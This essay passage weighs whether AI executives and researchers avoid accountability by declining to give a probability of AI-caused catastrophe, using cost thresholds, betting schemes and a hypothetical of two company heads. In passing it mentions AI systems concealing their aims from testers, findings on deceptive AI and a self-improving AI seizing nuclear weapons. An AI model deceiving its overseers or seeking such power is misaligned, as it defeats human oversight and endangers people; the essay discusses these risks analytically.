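Hassabis's position had hardly changed since a podcast interview in February 2024. According to a listener's summary, *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, he argued that if Hinton and LeCun disagree, nobody knows the risk, so putting a probability on it is nonsense, but that it isn't zero and deserves careful research.

Altman has said less. One list gives his estimate as ">0%" with the words "Big enough to take seriously", citing MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, an October 2025 interview with Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer. In September 2026, at most days before the release of OpenAI's Astra model, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

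Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave a similar answer in an August 2026 interview with Fortune (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). "It's not zero," she said, and anything beyond that was "just me guessing". She also said that it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk. In 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that runaway AI could be "a real problem", according to eWeek.

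Some of these phrases are more informative than others. "Not zero" rules out only perfect safety. "Non-negligible" and "big enough to take seriously" imply more, because a speaker who thinks the risk can't be ignored must think at least some precautions are worthwhile. But none of the phrases sets an upper limit, so someone whose P(doom) is 2% could use the same ones as someone whose P(doom) is 90%.

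### Why people decline

People may decline to give a number because they have no stable credence, as Ibrahim's remark about guessing suggests. They can still describe how their answer changes, as Emmett Shear did with his good days and bad days.

Others who decline may have an imprecise credence, meaning a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Hassabis's complaint about false precision fits this reading, though he didn't give a range. Alexander would reply that even a lightly held opinion is best stated as a number, because a probability describes how likely an outcome is relative to the alternatives, not how much the speaker knows. People who believe in imprecise credences would disagree, but they could still give their range.

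Alexander also offers a test for people who claim to know nothing about the risk. He argues that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people object that this is far too high, which shows that they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The 50% starting point is debatable, but the test works without it. An interviewer could ask Ibrahim whether the risk is above or below 50%, then whether it is above or below 10%, and stop when she didn't know.

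A third reason is that the question may be badly posed, as Isaac King argues about "P(doom)" in general. Fridman, for example, asked Hassabis for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, without mentioning AI or a date. Someone who rejects a question like that can answer a clearer one instead.

Yudkowsky does roughly this, although he objects more to the numbers than to the wording. According to *Yudkowsky on don't use p(doom)*, he thinks forcing intuitions into numerical form "may do violence to your own mind", and in 2008 he advised that "Numbers should come from numbers". He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Contributors to the discussion objected that this question doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and that several measures might work together when none is enough alone. One of them also noted that no policy prevents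 extinction for certain, so anyone who answers still has to decide whether a remaining risk of 10% or 1% is low enough.

People who avoid giving a number aren't always hiding their views. Yudkowsky avoids it, but he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and readers don't need a percentage to know what he thinks or to argue with it.

Finally, a person can have a number and keep it private. One contributor to the same discussion leaves numbers out of LessWrong posts because otherwise about half the comments would be about the number rather than the post's point. The head of an AI company could have less innocent reasons, such as to avoid alarming investors or regulators. Outsiders can rarely tell whether someone is withholding a number. Hassabis said he had no number, and nothing in his answer or Altman's shows that either man is concealing one.

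The charge of avoiding accountability is strongest against people who have a number but keep it private, at least when their decisions put others at risk. People whose credence is unstable or imprecise, or who have good objections to the question, avoid accountability only if they say less than they honestly could. Answering only "not zero" does say less, since hardly anyone who has thought about the subject for years believes nothing more specific.

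### What a decision needs

Even someone who must act on a view of the risk may not need an exact one. Suppose a precaution costs C and reduces the probability of catastrophe, p, by a fraction r. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the precaution is worth its cost when:

p × r × L > C

The decision therefore depends on whether p is above C / (r × L). If the precaution costs 1 unit, halves the risk and guards against a loss of 200 units, this threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 200), or 1%. A minister whose range is 5–50% should take the precaution and doesn't need to narrow the range first. A minister whose range is 0.1–10% can't tell whether the precaution is worthwhile, and has to find out more or explain how to choose without knowing.

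Each choice has its own threshold. If halting development would cost 40 units and remove the risk completely, the threshold for a halt would be 40 / 200, or 20%. The minister with a range of 5–50% would know that the precaution was worthwhile but not whether to call a halt. A commenter on an article by Hanania wrote that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction prompt very similar policies, because in either case people should try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. With these invented thresholds the commenter would be right, since the precaution is worthwhile at both figures and the halt at neither. But a policy with a threshold of 10% would be worthwhile only at the higher figure.

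Part of Hassabis's answer requires only that the risk exceed a threshold. Calling the risk non-negligible is enough to support more research, because the money spent is small next to the harm a catastrophe would do. But going ahead with powerful AI makes sense only if the risk is low enough to accept, and he gave no upper limit. He mentioned curing diseases and solving energy shortages, and said he would be really worried about humanity's other problems if AI weren't on its way. Someone might accept more risk for those benefits, but they don't make every level of risk acceptable. If he would call for a halt at 50%, then his "cautious optimism" depends on his believing that the risk is lower than that. The charge of avoiding accountability has force here because he left out his judgement of how much risk is acceptable and whether the actual risk is below that level, which his conclusion relies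 on.

The head of an AI company might argue that rivals will build the technology anyway. Suppose this executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the company abstains and 28% if it takes part, because it is more careful than the others. The reason for taking part is the difference of 2 percentage points, which publishing only the 28% wouldn't reveal. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, has given a figure of 25%. People can see from that figure how worried he is, but they need the rest of his reasoning to judge whether Anthropic should be building these models.

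### Numbers that answer for nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation applies to anyone who governs, but not to a private person offering odds on the Kentucky Derby. They write in AI as Normal Technology that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves", and they are right about this. A minister who closes a laboratory because "P(doom) is 10%" gives its owners nothing to examine. The minister could give them reasons to examine, without stating a probability, by explaining which tests a model failed and why nobody can recall it after release.

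Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is stricter. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments", she says in a September 2026 CNN story carried by Scripps News. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence may be fine in casual conversation, but that laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. The story contrasts predictions of extinction with Elon Musk's claim that SpaceX will put people on Mars in five to seven years, which anyone can test by asking whether the company has a working vehicle, a lander or a base there.

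Khlaaf's demand counts against Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade", since ten safe years wouldn't disprove it. It counts even more against "non-zero", which no number of safe years could disprove. Meeting the demand therefore requires different claims, about what AI systems will be able to do and what will stop them, rather than vaguer language.

Nate Soares doesn't think he needs to supply the details. He thinks an AI that could improve itself without human help would find methods humans can't imagine, so showing that it couldn't seize existing nuclear weapons, for example, wouldn't reassure him. His position is consistent, but it requires him to defend the claim about self-improvement. A critic can fairly ask what result would persuade him that AI systems aren't getting closer to improving themselves without human help.

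Publishing a number also carries little risk for the speaker. The Cosmos Institute points out that bookmakers and insurers lose money when their odds are wrong and so have to improve them, whereas people who give a bad P(doom) face no such market penalty. Even when outcomes are known, a forecaster's reputation may not depend on them, because a published forecast can embarrass its author only if someone else keeps the full record. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. His method didn't work especially well, but he advertised his successes heavily.

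Giving a number can also be evasive. "Between 1% and 99%" commits the speaker to little more than "non-zero" does. A speaker who gives a P(doom) of 10% without defining the outcome or the date can mean extinction by 2036 when addressing a worried audience and a loss of political control by the year 3000 when a sceptic objects, so neither could hold the speaker to the estimate.

An accurate number can also distract people from the question that matters. Harford recalls a manufacturer of mainframe computers whose planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. They hadn't thought seriously about whether mainframes or laptops and games consoles would supply that power. He wonders whether swapping P(doom) estimates is a way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them.

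### What a refusal leaves undecided

The Cosmos Institute observes that governments fund pandemic preparations without a headline probability for the next pandemic. They spread money over several approaches, look for cheap, reversible measures, and require visible progress before spending more. But people who defend numbers have a good reply when someone must choose between risks. The Institute also concedes that findings about deceptive AI, for example, aren't enough to decide how much to spend on alignment rather than on pandemics.

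A comment on *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that a decision-maker only wants to know what halves the risk. If passing a law would halve it, an adviser who insists that the risk is 27.45%, and that 13.725% is still too high, has added nothing useful. That is true when AI is the only subject, but choosing between risks requires at least a rough idea of their sizes. Suppose the same money could halve either the risk of extinction from AI or a 0.1% risk of extinction from a pandemic. Spending it on the pandemic removes 0.05 percentage points. Spending it on AI removes 5 points if that risk is 10%, but only 0.005 if it is 0.01%. An adviser who says only that both risks are real hasn't given the decision-maker enough information to choose.

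The other reply is that someone always decides what to do about AI, even if nobody estimates the risk. A government that considers the risk impossible to estimate can leave the law as it is and accept whatever risk the present pace of development carries, or ban development and accept the loss of whatever benefits AI would have brought. Uncertainty doesn't make either choice neutral, so the government should have to defend the one it makes.

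Refusals also distort published lists of estimates. A reader of *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, another post on the forum, complained that a range like the one in its title leaves out people who give a lower figure or refuse to give any. Such lists make experts look more alarmed than they are if the people who refuse are mostly unworried, and less alarmed if many of them are worried but cautious about their careers.

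### Better ways to be answerable

Publishing the parts of an estimate lets critics show where it goes wrong, whereas with only the final figure they can just say that it is too high or too low. In June 2025 Liam Robins, whose later estimate of 17.42% is mentioned above, listed 11 claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as "AGI isn't coming soon", and gave each a probability. As Robins recalls, they produced an "inside view" of about 37.5%. He thought that was far too high and adjusted it for various biases, which brought it down to 3.38%. In terms of odds, the adjustments made doom about 17 times less likely, which can't be seen from the final figure alone. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira then went through the claims with Robins one by one on Doom Debates, and Robins's figure had doubled by the end of the conversation.

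A person can also name in advance what would change their mind. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* imagines two people's reactions to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day:

| | Chance of the attack | P(doom) now | P(doom) after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | one in a million | one in a thousand |
| Worried person | 80% | 10% | 10.2% |

The worried person's figures are consistent if their P(doom) would fall to 9.2% without the attack, because 0.8 × 10.2% + 0.2 × 9.2% = 10%. The sceptic's figures can't all be right. A 1% chance of P(doom) reaching one in a thousand contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's entire P(doom). This is probably a slip, because the post describes the sceptic's change as tenfold when it is a thousandfold, and a rise to one in 100,000 would be consistent. The mistake still shows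 why giving numbers is useful, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only that doom was very unlikely but that a big cyberattack would be worrying.

A forecaster can also make each figure conditional on a policy. One contributor to *Yudkowsky on don't use p(doom)* recommends at least separating the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with current techniques from the overall risk. The first mostly reflects how hard the problem is, while the second also depends on how competently people respond. Another contributor objects that developers will use different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so the first figure could greatly overstate the danger. A forecaster can avoid this problem by stating the policy and leaving the techniques open, as in "12% under current law and 5% if every large training run needs a licence".

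People can be accountable for a decision without giving probabilities. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani describes a method in which people propose ideas, expose them to outside criticism, repeat both steps as often as the decision's importance warrants, and choose the idea that survives best. The process is open because others can take part at every stage. If two proposals survive, Masrani advises continuing until only one does, but a government with a deadline may not have time.

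Publishing a number carries no financial penalty for being wrong, unlike placing a bet. *How do we make uncertainty usable* gives the example of a company whose share price falls because traders think it might go bankrupt, and many other people then make different decisions. A reader adds that those traders have money at stake, while most researchers who quote a P(doom) don't.

An ordinary bet on doom fails because the person who bets on doom can't collect if they win. The usual solution is to pay that person up front and have them repay the money later if the world survives. Suppose Ann lends Bill $100 for ten years. At 4% interest he would normally repay $148. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die before then, he should be willing to promise up to $164, since he sees only a 90% chance of having to repay it. That is an interest rate of about 5.1%, so close to 4% that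 Bill's acceptance might only show that he needed the cash. Bets on nearer events, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular safety test by 2028, work much better, but it is still difficult to combine the probabilities of those events into an overall probability of doom.

### Two company heads

Suppose Nora and Karim each run an AI company. Asked about the danger, Nora says, "My P(doom) is 10%." Karim says, "I don't have a number, but the risk is real." Nora has told her listeners slightly more, since she has ruled out 1% and 50%. Neither has defined the catastrophe, given a date or explained why they are still building AI.

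A journalist asks Nora and Karim to explain their answers. Nora gives a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040 and, if that happens, a 20% chance that it kills everyone. Karim thinks someone will probably build it, and he mainly fears that nobody will be able to verify what it is trying to do. Listeners can argue with both of them, but only Nora has given figures that listeners can combine with their own estimates.

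When the journalist asks what would make them change course, Nora can't think of anything, but Karim promises to stop training any model that outside testers catch concealing its aims in more than one test in a thousand. This makes him more accountable than Nora, because the testers can publish their results and the public can see whether he keeps his promise.

Nora estimates that a licensing law would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. Karim will say only that the law would at least halve the risk. His answer is enough for a government that has already decided the risk justifies such a law, but not for one weighing the law's cost against spending on pandemics.

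The journalist finally asks how much risk is too much, which *A case for nuanced risk assessment* recommends asking policymakers. Nora would stop at 15% and Karim at 5%, so the journalist asks Karim whether he is confident that the risk is below 5%. He can answer without a P(doom). If he says yes, he has set an upper limit that other people can dispute. If he says he doesn't know, he has admitted that his company may already be breaking his own rule. If he says that his rivals would build the AI anyway, he has to explain why the world is safer with his company building it too.
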